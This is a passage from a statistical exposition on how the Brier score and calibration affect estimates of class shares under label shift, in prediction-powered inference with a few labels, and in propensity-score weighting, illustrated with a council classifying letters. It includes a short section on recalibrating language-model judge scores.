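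Earlier experiments had shown that the type of recalibration matters. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, changed the class shares in CIFAR-10 at random and measured the squared error of the estimated ratio of new to old shares. With severe shifts and 8,000 labelled images for recalibration, the median error of maximum likelihood was 0.0080 without recalibration, 0.0069 after temperature scaling, and 0.0002 after temperature scaling with an added constant for each class. For a typical class, the added constants bring the error to roughly 0.15 percentage points, compared with 0.9 without recalibration. Temperature scaling alone can leave the average prediction for a class above or below its actual share, and the constants correct this.

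Recalibration didn't always help. On photographs of retinas, when the share of healthy eyes fell from 73% to 50% and there were only 500 labelled images, recalibrating with the constants raised the error from 0.35 to 0.40. When the share rose to 90% and there were 1,500 labelled images, recalibration cut the error from 0.057 to 0.010.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with labelled sets of different sizes. The table gives mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000.

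| Method | Severe shift, 1,000 labels | Severe shift, 4,000 labels | Mild shift, 1,000 labels | Mild shift, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain counting | 53.2 | 49.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Maximum likelihood, no recalibration | 19.6 | 10.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature scaling | 13.5 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature scaling and constants | 5.0 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
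| Incremental updating, temperature scaling and constants | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.4 |

Under severe shifts, the quality of the recalibration matters far more than the number of labels. Under mild shifts with 1,000 labels, plain counting beats all the other methods in the table because its bias is small and, since it uses no labels, it avoids the noise that recalibration on 1,000 images adds. This supports the advice of Saerens and colleagues to test for a shift before correcting for one.

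The new method in the last row first counts the images the classifier is most certain about. It then goes through the rest in order of certainty, adjusts each prediction to the running estimate and counts the most probable class. The estimate is therefore accurate as long as the most probable class is right after the adjustment. This suits accurate image classifiers but not the council's classifier. Even with perfectly adjusted predictions of 0.80 and 0.23, the method would count 30% of letters as complaints when the true share is 40%.

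The two papers differ on which value to use for the old share p in the adjustment. Alexandari and colleagues recommend the average prediction on the held-out items, because the estimate then stays the same if nothing has changed. In the 2026 experiments, the share of labels gave better results when recalibration was missing or simple. The choice doesn't matter for the council if it recalibrates with a constant, because setting the constant to minimise log loss makes the average prediction equal the share of labels.

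Researchers still recalibrate neural networks. Moreo, González and del Coz (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis*, use the outputs of logistic regression as they are, but recalibrate image networks with temperature scaling and constants. Their method uses labelled items to estimate how common each combination of predicted probabilities is within each class, then finds the class shares that best explain the new predictions. It also gives a range of plausible shares, whose width they tune on held-out data in case the model is wrong. On 42 datasets, the method was competitive with the best existing ones. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) gives a theoretical guarantee for maximum likelihood with ready-made predictors. The resulting estimates are robust to outliers and to contaminated data, such as a few new letters that belong to neither class.

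### Too few labelled letters

Tasche calls his assumption of unlimited training data a severe restriction, since Forman had recommended these methods particularly for small training sets. The adjusted count shows how limited training data adds to the variance. Let s be the share of flagged letters among n new ones, and suppose the council measures the true positive rate (TPR) on m₁ labelled complaints and the false positive rate (FPR) on m₀ other labelled letters. The variance of the estimate is approximately

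[s(1 − s)/n + q² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − q)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / (TPR − FPR)²

Only the first term shrinks as the council collects more unread letters. The classifier in the running example has rates of 0.6 and 0.1. If 40% of the new letters are complaints, and the rates were estimated from 1,000 labelled letters of which 200 are complaints, the standard error with 1,000 new letters is 4.2 percentage points, compared with 2.9 if the rates were known exactly. With a million new letters, it is still 3.1 points.

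A better classifier reduces all three terms, because the gap between the rates divides the whole expression. But the terms for the labelled letters also change with the share of complaints. In the two-feature example, with 1,000 labelled letters and a training share of 20%, feature A's true positive rate of 0.5 is estimated from only 200 complaints. At a new share of 80%, the uncertainty in that estimate raises feature A's standard error from 3.1 to 6.4 points. Feature B's rises only from 1.9 to 2.0, so choosing by the training score loses much more precision than the formula for unlimited labelled data implies.

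Maximum likelihood also no longer has the smallest variance when the training data are limited. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* constructs an estimator that uses both samples, and proves that it has the smallest asymptotic variance in a large family that includes the adjusted counts and maximum likelihood. In its experiments, the improvement was especially large when the new items far outnumbered the labelled ones, as they do for the council.

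### When the share isn't the only thing that changes

All of this assumes that complaints and other letters keep their features. Suppose instead that a new housing law prompts many more tenants to write, but letters with given features are as likely to be complaints as before (covariate shift). With the three-output classifier, 1,000 new letters might look like this:

| Prediction | Training letters | New letters | Complaints among the new letters |
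|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 200 | 200 | 120 |
| 0.34 | 200 | 500 | 170 |
| 0.02 | 600 | 300 | 6 |

Averaging the predictions gives exactly the true share, 29.6%. Maximum likelihood, which assumes prior probability shift, gives 58%. The variance formula doesn't apply, and a standard error of two or three points on the 58% estimate would be useless because the estimate is about 28 points too high.

The council can sometimes detect the mistake from the new letters. The adjusted count gives 20% with a threshold of 0.5 and 64% with a threshold of 0.2. This difference is far too large for chance, so the council can rule out prior probability shift. However, it can never confirm prior probability shift from unlabelled letters.

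A classifier that doesn't recognise landlord letters would hide the problem completely, because it gives 0.6 to 200 letters and 0.1 to 800, just as in the training data. Every method in this report then estimates a share of 20%. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, analyses how discarding features affects the two kinds of shift. Prior probability shift persists, and the loss of information only increases the variance. Covariate shift generally doesn't persist. He proves that it does so for every possible test population only if the reduced features give the same probabilities as the full ones. Under covariate shift, a classifier can therefore be perfectly calibrated on the training data and still give a biased average, and no simple correction based on flagged letters works.

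Even with the right features, averaging the predictions depends on how accurate the classifier is on the letters that have become common. The council estimated the 0.34 for landlord letters from 200 labelled ones, so it has a standard error of 3.3 points. These letters are now half of the total, so they add 1.7 points to the standard error of the share. In *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, Tasche suggests a cross-check that averages the training labels instead, weighting each letter by how much more or less common its features have become. The weights here are 1, 2.5 and 0.5, and the result is again 29.6%. The check is informative when the analyst estimates the weights separately from the predictions, as is usual when there are many features.

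Both kinds of shift can also happen together. Tasche shows that factorizable joint shift, a model general enough to include both, doesn't determine the share of complaints without further assumptions. The share can be determined under a narrower model, in which the mix of districts changes along with the share but the complaints from each district keep their other features. The council can then apply the usual corrections within each district and add up the results.

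Labeling a few of the new letters can show which kind of shift has occurred. If a clerk reads 50 of the new landlord letters, about 17 will be complaints under covariate shift, but about 37 will be if prior probability shift has raised the share of complaints among all letters to 58%.

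## How does the Brier score affect an estimate that also uses some labelled target data?

If a clerk reads some of the new letters, the council no longer has to guess which kind of shift has occurred. It can average the classifier's predictions over all the new letters, then add the mean error (label minus prediction) on the letters the clerk has read. This estimate is right on average, whatever has changed. The Brier score still affects its variance, but now through calibration error as well as refinement error.

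### How the correction works

Let N be the number of all new letters and n the number that a clerk reads, chosen at random. The estimate is

mean of h over all N letters + mean of (y − h) over the n read letters

Suppose 40% of the new letters are complaints, but the classifier still gives its old outputs of 0.6 and 0.1, and its predictions average 0.25. If the clerk reads 200 letters, about 80 will be complaints, while the predictions for those letters add up to about 50. The mean error is about 30/200 = 0.15, so the corrected estimate is about 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40. In the covariate shift example, the predictions already averaged the true 29.6%, so the mean error is about zero and the correction barely changes the estimate.

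The estimate is unbiased because the first mean has expected value E[h] and the second has expected value q − E[h], which add up to q. Since E[h] cancels, the classifier doesn't have to be calibrated or even useful. The proof requires only that the clerk reads a random sample and that the council fixed the classifier before seeing those labels.

Rearranging the formula shows what the predictions contribute:

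share of complaints among the read letters + (mean of h over all letters − mean of h over the read letters)

Suppose 20% of the letters are complaints, and the clerk's 200 letters include 46 with a prediction of 0.6, where 40 would be typical. The clerk finds 44 complaints, or 22%. The predictions average 0.215 for these letters but 0.2 for all letters, so the sample contains slightly too many likely complaints. Subtracting the difference of 0.015 lowers the estimate from 22% to 20.5%.

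### Where the estimator comes from

Survey statisticians have used this formula for fifty years. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, traces it to Cassel, Särndal and Wretman, who published it as the difference estimator in 1976. In their setting, the predictions came from a simple model based on census or administrative records for the whole population, and the outcomes from a survey of a few people.

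Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao derived a more general version in 1994 while studying missing data. Their method, augmented inverse-probability weighting, divides each observed error by the probability of observing it. If the clerk reads every letter with the same probability, n/N, this gives the difference estimator. The method also allows unequal probabilities, for example if the clerk reads every letter about gas leaks and one in fifty of the others.

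In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues brought the idea to machine learning, where the predictions come from a model that the analyst may know nothing about. They extended it from averages to medians and regression coefficients, with confidence intervals that are valid however bad the model is. They note that their estimator of an average is the difference estimator. Mozer nevertheless thinks that the two fields have worked in isolation and that this has hurt both.

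The original version of prediction-powered inference averages the predictions over only the unread letters. This makes a negligible difference when the clerk reads one letter in a thousand, but it removes the whole benefit of a calibrated classifier when the clerk reads half of them. For the classifier with outputs of 0.6 and 0.1, n times the variance is then 0.16, the same as for the labels alone. It would be 0.14 if the average included the read letters.

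### How the Brier score enters the variance

The error of the estimate has two parts:

(share among all N letters − q) + (mean error among the read letters − mean error among all letters)

The first part would remain even if a clerk read everything, and its variance is Var(y)/N. The second comes from reading only n of the letters. Since the clerk picks them at random, this part averages zero for any given set of N letters, so it is uncorrelated with the first and the variances add up:

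variance = Var(y)/N + (1/n − 1/N) × Var(y − h)

Multiplying by n gives

n × variance = (n/N) × Var(y) + (1 − n/N) × Var(y − h)

The labelled share of the letters contributes the full variance of the labels, q(1 − q), and the rest contributes only the variance of the prediction errors. If the council cares only about the letters it has received, the labelled share contributes no variance.

The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. The mean of (y − h)² is the Brier score, so

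Var(y − h) = Brier score − (mean error)²

If the unread letters far outnumber the read ones, the variance is almost exactly this quantity divided by n. The table gives results for 200 read letters and an unlimited number of unread ones, with a true share of 20%.

| Predictions | Brier score | Squared mean error | Var(y − h) | Standard error | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
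| None | | | 0.160 | 2.8 points | 200 |
| Calibrated: 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.120 | 0 | 0.120 | 2.4 points | 267 |
| All 0.1 too high: 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.130 | 0.010 | 0.120 | 2.4 points | 267 |
| Exaggerated: 0.9 and 0.02 | 0.143 | 0.00002 | 0.143 | 2.7 points | 224 |
| Yes or no: 1 and 0 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.160 | 2.8 points | 200 |

The calibrated classifier cuts the variance by 25%, which is its skill score. The exaggerated outputs contain the same information but cut the variance by only 11%. The difference of 14 percentage points is the calibration error of 0.023 divided by the uncertainty of 0.16. When the council estimated the share from unread letters alone, recalibration could correct this error without changing the variance, but here the error directly increases the variance.

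A constant offset, however, does no harm. If all predictions are 0.1 too high, subtracting the mean error removes the offset exactly. The estimator is therefore robust to a change in the share of complaints. When 40% of the letters are complaints and the classifier still gives its old outputs, its Brier score is 0.195, but 0.0225 of that is the squared mean error. The remaining 0.1725 is only slightly more than the 0.1714 for perfectly adjusted predictions, and 28% less than the 0.24 for labels alone.

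Two recent papers derive the same variance in general form. Lee and Kim (2026) show in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* that a wrong model makes the estimate noisier without biasing it. They also prove that no method can do better in large samples if the predictions equal the true probabilities given the features. Their simplified formula for the variance, [Var(h) + (N/n) Var(y − h)]/N, is correct only for calibrated predictions. For the exaggerated outputs, with 200 of 1,000 letters read, it overstates the variance by 15%.

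In *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, van der Laan and van der Laan (2026) show that using predictions h instead of η, the true probability given all the features, adds (1 − n/N) × Var(h − η) to n times the variance. Suppose the features include whether a letter mentions a landlord, so that the best possible value is 0.105. The calibrated classifier that doesn't recognise landlord letters is then 0.015 worse than the best value, and the exaggerated one is 0.038 worse. Recalibration can remove the 0.023 difference between the two classifiers, but only a better classifier can remove the remaining 0.015.

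### A better classifier pays off at the other end

With 200 labels, a million unread letters and the calibrated classifier, the council's estimate is as precise as one from 267 labels. Under prior probability shift with known error rates, the million letters alone gave the precision of 250,000 labels. Avoiding that assumption therefore loses a great deal of precision. If the assumption is false, however, the extra precision is useless, as with the estimate of 58% for a true share of 29.6%.

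With new labels, the variance is proportional to the Brier score of a calibrated classifier, so improving a strong classifier helps most, whereas without them improving a weak one does. Lowering the score from 0.02 to 0.005 halves the standard error when new labels are used. Lowering it from 0.155 to 0.14 reduces the standard error by only 5%, although the same change halved it without labels.

A council that plans to read a few hundred letters anyway therefore gains little from a mediocre classifier. A classifier with a skill of 0.05 reduces the reading by 5%.

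### When the predictions make the estimate worse

The predictions increase the variance if the Brier score minus the squared mean error exceeds the uncertainty, q(1 − q). *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the clerk reads only a small part of the letters, the predictions reduce the variance if Var(h) < 2 Cov(y, h). A calibrated classifier meets this condition unless it gives every letter the same prediction, because the covariance of its predictions with the labels equals the variance of its predictions. An overconfident classifier can fail it because its predictions vary too much for the information they carry.

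Yes-or-no predictions are an extreme form of overconfidence, and they can fail to help even when the classifier is fairly accurate. Angelopoulos and colleagues consider a classifier with the same error rate in each class. For its predictions to help, that rate must be below 25% when half of the items are positive, and below about 9.5% when 10% are positive. A classifier that is right about 90% of positives and 90% of negatives therefore increases the variance of an estimate of a 10% share if the analyst uses its yes-or-no decisions. If the analyst instead replaces "yes" with 0.5 and "no" with 0.012, the true probabilities that such items are positive, the same classifier cuts the variance by 39%.

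Angelopoulos and colleagues also give two cases from their own data where the method needed more labels than a test using the labels alone. In an analysis of deforestation in the Amazon, they replaced a good model of the satellite data with an ordinary linear regression. The method then needed 40 labelled places to reject a null hypothesis that the labels alone could reject with 35. In an analysis of protein structures, they kept the good predictions but cut the unlabelled data to 1,000 items, and the method needed 869 labels instead of 652.

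The estimate stays unbiased in all these cases, but it can be too imprecise to be useful. If the council entered the exaggerated predictions as percentages, 90 and 2 instead of 0.9 and 0.02, the mean error would still correct the average. However, the standard error with 200 labels would be about 250 percentage points, for a quantity that lies between 0 and 100%.

### Giving the predictions less weight

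A simple protection is to multiply the adjustment by a weight λ:

share among the read letters + λ × (mean of h over all letters − mean of h over the read letters)

With λ = 1 this is the difference estimator, and with λ = 0 it uses the labels alone. The best weight is

λ = Cov(y, h) / Var(h)

which is the slope of a straight line fitted to the labels as a function of the predictions. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic introduced this version as PPI++ in 2023. Mozer points out that it has the same formula as the generalized regression estimator from survey sampling.

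For the exaggerated outputs, the best weight is 0.57, which brings the variance back down to that of the calibrated classifier. This works because a straight line can always map two outputs to their true probabilities, but it may not be able to map more than two. For example, the classifier that recognises landlord letters might give 0.9, 0.1 and 0.02 instead of 0.6, 0.34 and 0.02, overestimating the probability for one group and underestimating it for another.

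| Use of the predictions | Var(y − h) | Reduction compared with labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.160 | |
| Predictions as they are | 0.134 | 16% |
| Best weight λ | 0.116 | 28% |
| Full recalibration | 0.105 | 35% |

### Recalibrating on the same labels

Van der Laan and van der Laan propose to recalibrate the predictions on the labelled items first. "Calibeating" is Foster and Hart's word for beating a forecaster by recalibrating the forecasts. The procedure is short:

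1. Fit a function that maps predictions to labels on the n read letters, by least squares.
2. Apply it to the predictions for all N letters.
3. Average the results.

The recalibrated estimate needs no separate correction, because a least-squares fit with an intercept has a mean error of exactly zero on the letters used to fit it. Suppose that in the earlier sample, 28 of the 46 letters with a prediction of 0.6 are complaints, as are 16 of the other 154. The recalibrated predictions are then 0.609 and 0.104. One fifth of all the letters had an original prediction of 0.6, so the estimate is 0.2 × 0.609 + 0.8 × 0.104 = 0.205, as before.

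They study linear recalibration and isotonic regression. Linear recalibration fits a straight line, and they prove that it is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples as long as λ can take any value. In large samples, isotonic regression gives the lowest variance that any non-decreasing function of the predictions can achieve, and this is never higher than the variance from the labels alone. Compared with the labels alone, it reduces n times the variance by (1 − n/N) times the variance of the recalibrated predictions. If the classifier ranks its groups correctly, the variance of the recalibrated predictions is the resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures information, so the resolution determines how many labels the classifier saves.

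The standard software for PPI++ keeps λ between 0 and 1, which helps with overconfident predictions but not with underconfident ones, which need λ above 1. Van der Laan and van der Laan compared the restricted and unrestricted weights on three public datasets, of forest cover, galaxies and incomes, with ten sample sizes each. The unrestricted weight had the lower mean squared error in 29 of the 30 comparisons.

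One simulation with a true share of 50% used predictions made by distorting the true probabilities with a curve that almost preserved their order. With 400 labelled and 6,400 unlabelled items, the root mean squared error of prediction-powered inference was 1.72 percentage points with the distorted predictions and about 1.65 after recalibration. The labels alone would have given 2.5. Most of the gain therefore came from using the predictions, and recalibration added a little.

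Recalibration has nothing to correct when the predictions are already good, and with few labels it can increase the variance of the estimate. On the galaxy data with 50 labels, isotonic regression gave a variance about 10% higher than the unchanged predictions did. With 1,000 labels, the two variances were within about 5% of each other, and both were just over a third of the variance from using the labels alone.

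### Judging language models

Recalibration makes a far bigger difference when the predictions are not probabilities. Researchers often use one language model to judge the answers of another, because human judgements are expensive. Van der Laan and van der Laan tested recalibration in this setting on two public benchmarks. In the first, each item is a pair of answers from the same model, one correct and one incorrect, and the aim is to estimate how often the first answer is the correct one. In the second, it is to estimate how often people prefer one model's answer to another's. The table gives mean squared errors with 100 human labels, averaged over several judges and models.

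| Method | Correct answers | Human preference |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, averaged over unlabelled items | 0.534 | 0.495 |
| Raw scores, averaged over all items | 0.353 | 0.440 |
| Labels alone | 0.00201 | 0.00143 |
| Linear recalibration | 0.00181 | 0.00139 |

Using the raw scores made the mean squared error on the first benchmark 266 times as large as it was without the judges. A typical error was 73 percentage points, which is impossible if predictions lie between 0 and 1. Var(y − h) would then be at most 1, so with 100 labels the mean squared error would be at most about 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points. Some judges must have given scores on a much wider scale, like the council's percentages. Two judges, Skywork and Athene, caused the largest losses. The result therefore shows the effect of not checking the scale and is little evidence about ordinary overconfidence.

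After recalibration, the judges reduced the error by about 10% on the first benchmark and 2% on the second. These reductions are small because the scores contain little information about these labels.

On mathematics problems, a third judge, ArmoRM, ranked answers well but had a poor Brier score. The share of answers that were correct rose from 8% in the lowest of twelve score groups to 92% in the highest. Yet the Brier score was 0.468, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Fitting a logistic curve to 100 labels reduced it to 0.202 on the remaining answers.

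### How many labels are enough?

All these methods estimate the weight or the recalibration from the same few labels that they are meant to improve on. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated what this costs for PPI++ with an unlimited number of unlabelled items. If the predictions are unrelated to the labels, the best λ is zero, but the estimated λ differs from zero by chance and adds noise. For normally distributed data, PPI++ beats the labels alone only if the correlation between predictions and labels is above

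1/√(n − 2)

For a calibrated classifier, the squared correlation equals the skill score, so the condition becomes skill > 1/(n − 2). The council's classifier has a skill of 0.25 and needs more than 6 labels. If only 2% of letters are complaints, its skill is 0.05 and it needs more than 22 labels. Labels of 0 and 1 aren't normally distributed, so these numbers are only a rule of thumb. About two in three samples of 22 letters from that population would contain no complaints.

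Mani and colleagues also tested the method on protein data, where the predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the labels. PPI++ reduced the error only with about 10 or more labels.

A more serious problem is that the reported intervals are too narrow. If the same labels determine both λ and the standard error, the formula always gives a smaller variance than it does for the labels alone, even when the true variance is larger, so an analyst can't conclude from a narrower interval that the predictions helped. On the protein data with 20 labels, these intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Cross-fitting avoids this problem by estimating λ on one half of the labels and applying it to the other half, and vice versa. It also removes a small bias, but each λ comes from half as many labels, so the threshold for improvement rises to 1/√(n/2 − 2).

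Isotonic regression adapts more closely to the labels and has the same problem to a greater degree. In van der Laan and van der Laan's simulations with 20 labels, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true share 81% to 87% of the time. They also tried a leave-one-out version, which recalibrates each item's prediction using all the other labels. This raised coverage to between 90.5% and 92.5%, but widened the intervals and made the estimates slightly less accurate.

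More flexible recalibration can be much less accurate than using the labels alone when there are few labels. The same simulations included a 2025 method by Ji, Lei and Zrnic, with a neural network as the recalibration function. With 50 or more labels, its typical error was 58% to 67% of the error from the labels alone. With 20 labels and strongly distorted predictions, its typical error was nearly ten times that of the labels alone. In the worst run, the network gave almost the same output for every item, and the method compensated with a weight of 1,238.

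With a few dozen labels, the council should therefore fit only a straight line, or use the labels alone if it has no evidence that the classifier is any good. Isotonic regression is worth trying with a few hundred labels, especially if the classifier overrates some groups and underrates others.

### Which letters should the clerk read?

Mozer argues that users of prediction-powered inference could borrow other methods from survey research besides the formula. One example is Neyman's 1934 rule for dividing a fixed amount of work between groups. Under this rule, the clerk should read more letters where the prediction errors vary more. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.49 among letters with a prediction of 0.6 and 0.30 among those with a prediction of 0.1. The rule therefore takes 58 of the 200 read letters from the first group instead of the usual 40. Estimating the share separately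 in each group then lowers n times the variance from 0.120 to 0.114, a modest gain that requires reading no extra letters.

If the clerk chooses letters in some other way, the correction may be wrong. For example, if the clerk reads only letters that reached the complaints desk, their mean error may differ from that of the other letters, and reading more letters from the desk won't reveal the difference. Song and colleagues compared methods on house prices, using predictions from satellite images. When the chance of observing a price depended on the price itself, every method was biased, including the one that used only the observed prices.

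In another test, the intervals were too narrow when the classifier was trained on the same labels used for the correction. A council that has only one set of labels can avoid this with cross-validation.

A correction from one population may also be wrong for another. If the council measures a mean error of zero in January, when 20% of the letters are complaints, and reuses it in December, when 40% are, it will estimate 25%. The same problem arises when the council compares districts. Suppose the true shares are 30% in one district and 20% in another, but the classifier's predictions average 25% in both. A correction pooled over equal numbers of letters from both districts is zero, so both estimates stay at 25% and the ten-point difference is lost. Mozer shows that more labels don't reduce this bias, because it depends only on the difference between the two mean errors. The council has to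 correct each district with its own labels, so the clerk has to read a few hundred letters in each district to get steady estimates for all of them.

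## When does a better Brier score increase the variance of an estimate?

A better Brier score can increase the variance of an estimate when the analyst divides by the classifier's probabilities instead of averaging them. This happens in studies of treatment effects, where the classifier predicts who received the treatment rather than their outcomes.

### Weighting by the probability of treatment

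Suppose the council offers unemployed residents a language course and wants to know what share of them would find work within six months if they all took it. It can observe this outcome only for people who took the course, and they may differ from the rest. For example, younger people may be more likely both to enrol and to find work. Age would then be a confounder, a feature that affects both the treatment and the outcome, and it would bias a simple comparison.

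The propensity score, e, is the probability that a person receives the treatment given their features. Rosenbaum and Rubin showed in 1983 that adjusting for this one number removes all the bias from those features. One way to adjust is inverse-probability weighting, which gives each treated person a weight of 1/e. If one in ten people of some kind take the course, each of them stands in for ten. Write T = 1 for people who took the course and Y = 1 for people who found work. The estimate is

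(1/n) Σ T × Y / e

Among people with the same e, a share e took the course and contribute to the sum, and dividing by e makes up for those who didn't. The estimate is unbiased if the features include every confounder and e is never zero. Weighting the people who did not take the course by 1/(1 − e) estimates the share who would find work without it, and the difference between the two shares estimates the effect of the course.

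### A variable that only predicts treatment

Half of the residents live near the school and take the course with probability 0.9. The others live far away and take it with probability 0.1. Distance has no effect on finding work, and half of the people in each group would find work after the course.

A model that uses distance has a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A model that ignores distance gives everyone 0.5 and scores 0.25. Both are calibrated, and both lead to unbiased estimates. Because Y is 0 or 1, the variance per person (the variance of the estimate times n) is

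0.5 × mean of 1/e − 0.5²

| | Using distance | Ignoring distance |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Weights of people who took the course | 10 and 1.11 | 2 |
| Mean of 1/e | 5.56 | 2 |
| Variance per person | 2.53 | 0.75 |
| Standard error with 1,000 residents | 5.0 points | 2.7 points |

The model with the better Brier score has more than three times the variance. Of 1,000 residents, about 50 distant ones take the course, and their combined weight equals that of the 450 nearby ones who take it. The estimate therefore rises sharply if a few of those 50 find work by luck. Because the weights are uneven, these 500 people are only as informative as 180 people with equal weights.

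Ignoring a feature replaces each probability e with its group's average. This lowers the resolution, so the Brier score gets worse. It also lowers the mean of 1/e, because 1/e is convex. But when the council estimated the share of complaints, the same loss of resolution increased the variance.

### True and estimated probabilities

*Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Using the Estimated Propensity Score* (Hirano, Imbens and Ridder, 2003) shows that weighting with a flexible estimate of the propensity scores from the same data, rather than with the true scores, gives the lowest large-sample variance possible with the given features.

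Suppose everyone has a true probability of 0.5 of taking the course, but 530 of 1,000 residents take it, and 265 of them find work. Weighting by the inverse of the true probability gives an estimated employment rate of 265 × 2/1,000 = 53%. Using the estimated probability of 0.53 instead gives 265/530 = 50%, because it corrects for the 30 extra participants. The true probability has the best expected Brier score on new people but gives the noisier estimate.

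Let η be the probability that a person with given features finds work after the course. With estimated propensity scores, the variance per person in large samples is

variance of η + mean of η(1 − η)/e

Now add recent work, a feature that predicts only the outcome. Suppose that 90% of people who have worked recently would find work after the course, compared with 10% of the others, and that recent work is unrelated to distance and enrolment.

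| Features in the propensity model | Brier score | Variance, true probabilities | Variance, estimated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Distance | 0.09 | 2.53 | 1.39 |
| Recent work | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Distance and recent work | 0.09 | 2.53 | 0.66 |

Including recent employment in the model doesn't improve the prediction of who enrols, but it cuts the variance of the estimate by a third because the estimated probabilities then correct for chance differences in recent employment between participants and others. *Variance reduction in randomised trials by inverse probability weighting* applies the same correction to trials, where researchers already know the probability of treatment.

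Estimating the probabilities works less well when there are many small groups. If the model includes each resident's street, some streets will have no participants, and the formula for large samples no longer holds. *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* (2022) points out that using the true probabilities can merge groups that differ only in irrelevant ways, which can reduce the variance. Herren and Hahn (2023), in *On true versus estimated propensity scores for treatment effect estimation*, also find that knowing the true probabilities sometimes improves precision if the analyst modifies the estimator.

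### Evidence on choosing variables

Many researchers report the AUC of their propensity model as evidence that the model is adequate. Brookhart, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2006) tested this practice by simulation in *Variable Selection for Propensity Score Models*. They generated 1,000 datasets of 500 people, about half of them treated, with one confounder, one variable that affected only the outcome and one that affected only the treatment. The outcome was a count, and the true effect was 0.5 on the log scale. They adjusted for the propensity score in a regression instead of weighting by it.

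| Variables in the propensity model | AUC | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | 0.67 | −0.003 | 0.032 |
| Confounder, outcome-only | 0.67 | −0.003 | 0.022 |
| Confounder, treatment-only | 0.82 | −0.007 | 0.044 |
| All three | 0.82 | −0.006 | 0.031 |
| Treatment-only | 0.76 | 0.734 | 0.046 |
| None (no adjustment) | | 0.594 | 0.039 |

Brookhart and colleagues found that adding the treatment-only variable to the best model raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.82 and the variance by about 40%. When they instead compared people within fifths of the propensity score, the same addition quadrupled the variance. A model therefore doesn't need a high AUC to remove bias.

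A higher AUC doesn't guarantee a less biased estimate. The model with only the treatment-only variable had a higher AUC than the model with the confounder, but its estimate was more biased than the unadjusted one. For example, if distance from the school is the treatment-only variable, then among people at the same distance, a larger share of the remaining differences in enrolment comes from the confounder, which increases the bias.

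Choi and Brookhart, in *Effects of Adjusting for Instrumental Variables on the Bias and Precision*, found that variables that predict only the treatment also make weighted estimates less accurate. *Patient-Reported Health Status and Clinical Outcomes After CTO-PCI Versus Optimal Medical Therapy* shows the problem in a comparison of drug treatment with a procedure that opens blocked coronary arteries. The propensity model had an AUC of 0.862, but one patient had a weight of 33.5, and the weighted sample had an effective size of only about 45 patients. The researchers switched to more stable weights that favour patients who could plausibly have received either treatment, so the result describes those patients rather than everyone in the study.

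### When leaving out a variable causes bias

All this assumes the analyst knows which variables don't affect the outcome. Suppose distance does affect it, and 70% of nearby residents but only 30% of distant ones would find work after the course. The true share is still 50%, but ignoring distance gives an estimate of 66%, because nine in ten participants live nearby. The model that gives everyone 0.5 is still perfectly calibrated, even though it leads to this error.

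If the difference is small, ignoring distance may still be better. Suppose the shares are 52% and 48%, so the bias is 1.6 points. With 1,000 residents, the typical error (the root mean squared error) is 3.2 points without distance and 4.9 with it. With 10,000, it is 1.8 without distance and 1.6 with it, because a larger sample reduces the variance but not the bias. Brookhart and colleagues similarly found that leaving out a confounder with a strong effect on treatment and a weak one on the outcome could help in very small studies, but much less often with 2,500 people.

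Measures of predictive accuracy don't reveal a missing confounder. In the simulations in *Weaknesses of goodness-of-fit tests for evaluating propensity score models*, a standard test of fit and the AUC gave the same results whether or not the model included an important confounder. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference*, a guide for applied researchers, therefore recommends using knowledge of the subject to choose variables that affect the outcome.

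### When a better Brier score helps

Lowering the Brier score by removing calibration error can greatly improve the estimate. Suppose the model that uses distance is overconfident and outputs 0.05 and 0.95 instead of 0.1 and 0.9. Its Brier score rises only from 0.09 to 0.0925, but distant participants get a weight of 20 instead of 10. The estimated share who would find work rises from 50% to 74%, and the variance per person rises from 2.5 to 9.7. Dividing by the sum of the weights would remove the bias here, but only because distance doesn't affect the outcome.

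The effect of a wrong probability on an inverse-probability weight depends on the ratio of the true probability to the stated one. *Regularized calibrated estimation of propensity scores with model misspecification and high-dimensional data* (2017) uses this ratio to define the error of a propensity score. Stating 0.05 instead of 0.1 doubles the weight, while stating 0.45 instead of 0.5 raises it by 11%. Both errors add 0.0025 to the Brier score, so the score is a poor measure of errors near zero, where they change the weight most.

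*Calibrated and Conformal Propensity Scores for Causal Effect Estimation* (Deshpande and Kuleshov, 2023) proves that a calibrated model's probabilities stay within the range of the true probabilities, because each is an average of true probabilities. If every true probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9, for example, so does every calibrated one. In four simulated drug studies, recalibration reduced the average error of the weighted estimate from 0.348 to 0.107, from 0.211 to 0.195, from 0.164 to 0.148, and from 0.075 to 0.048. In a simulated genetic study, where the treatments were 1,000 gene variants, recalibration reduced the error from 1,456 to 18 with a naive Bayes model and from 28 to 24 with logistic regression, which gives less extreme probabilities.

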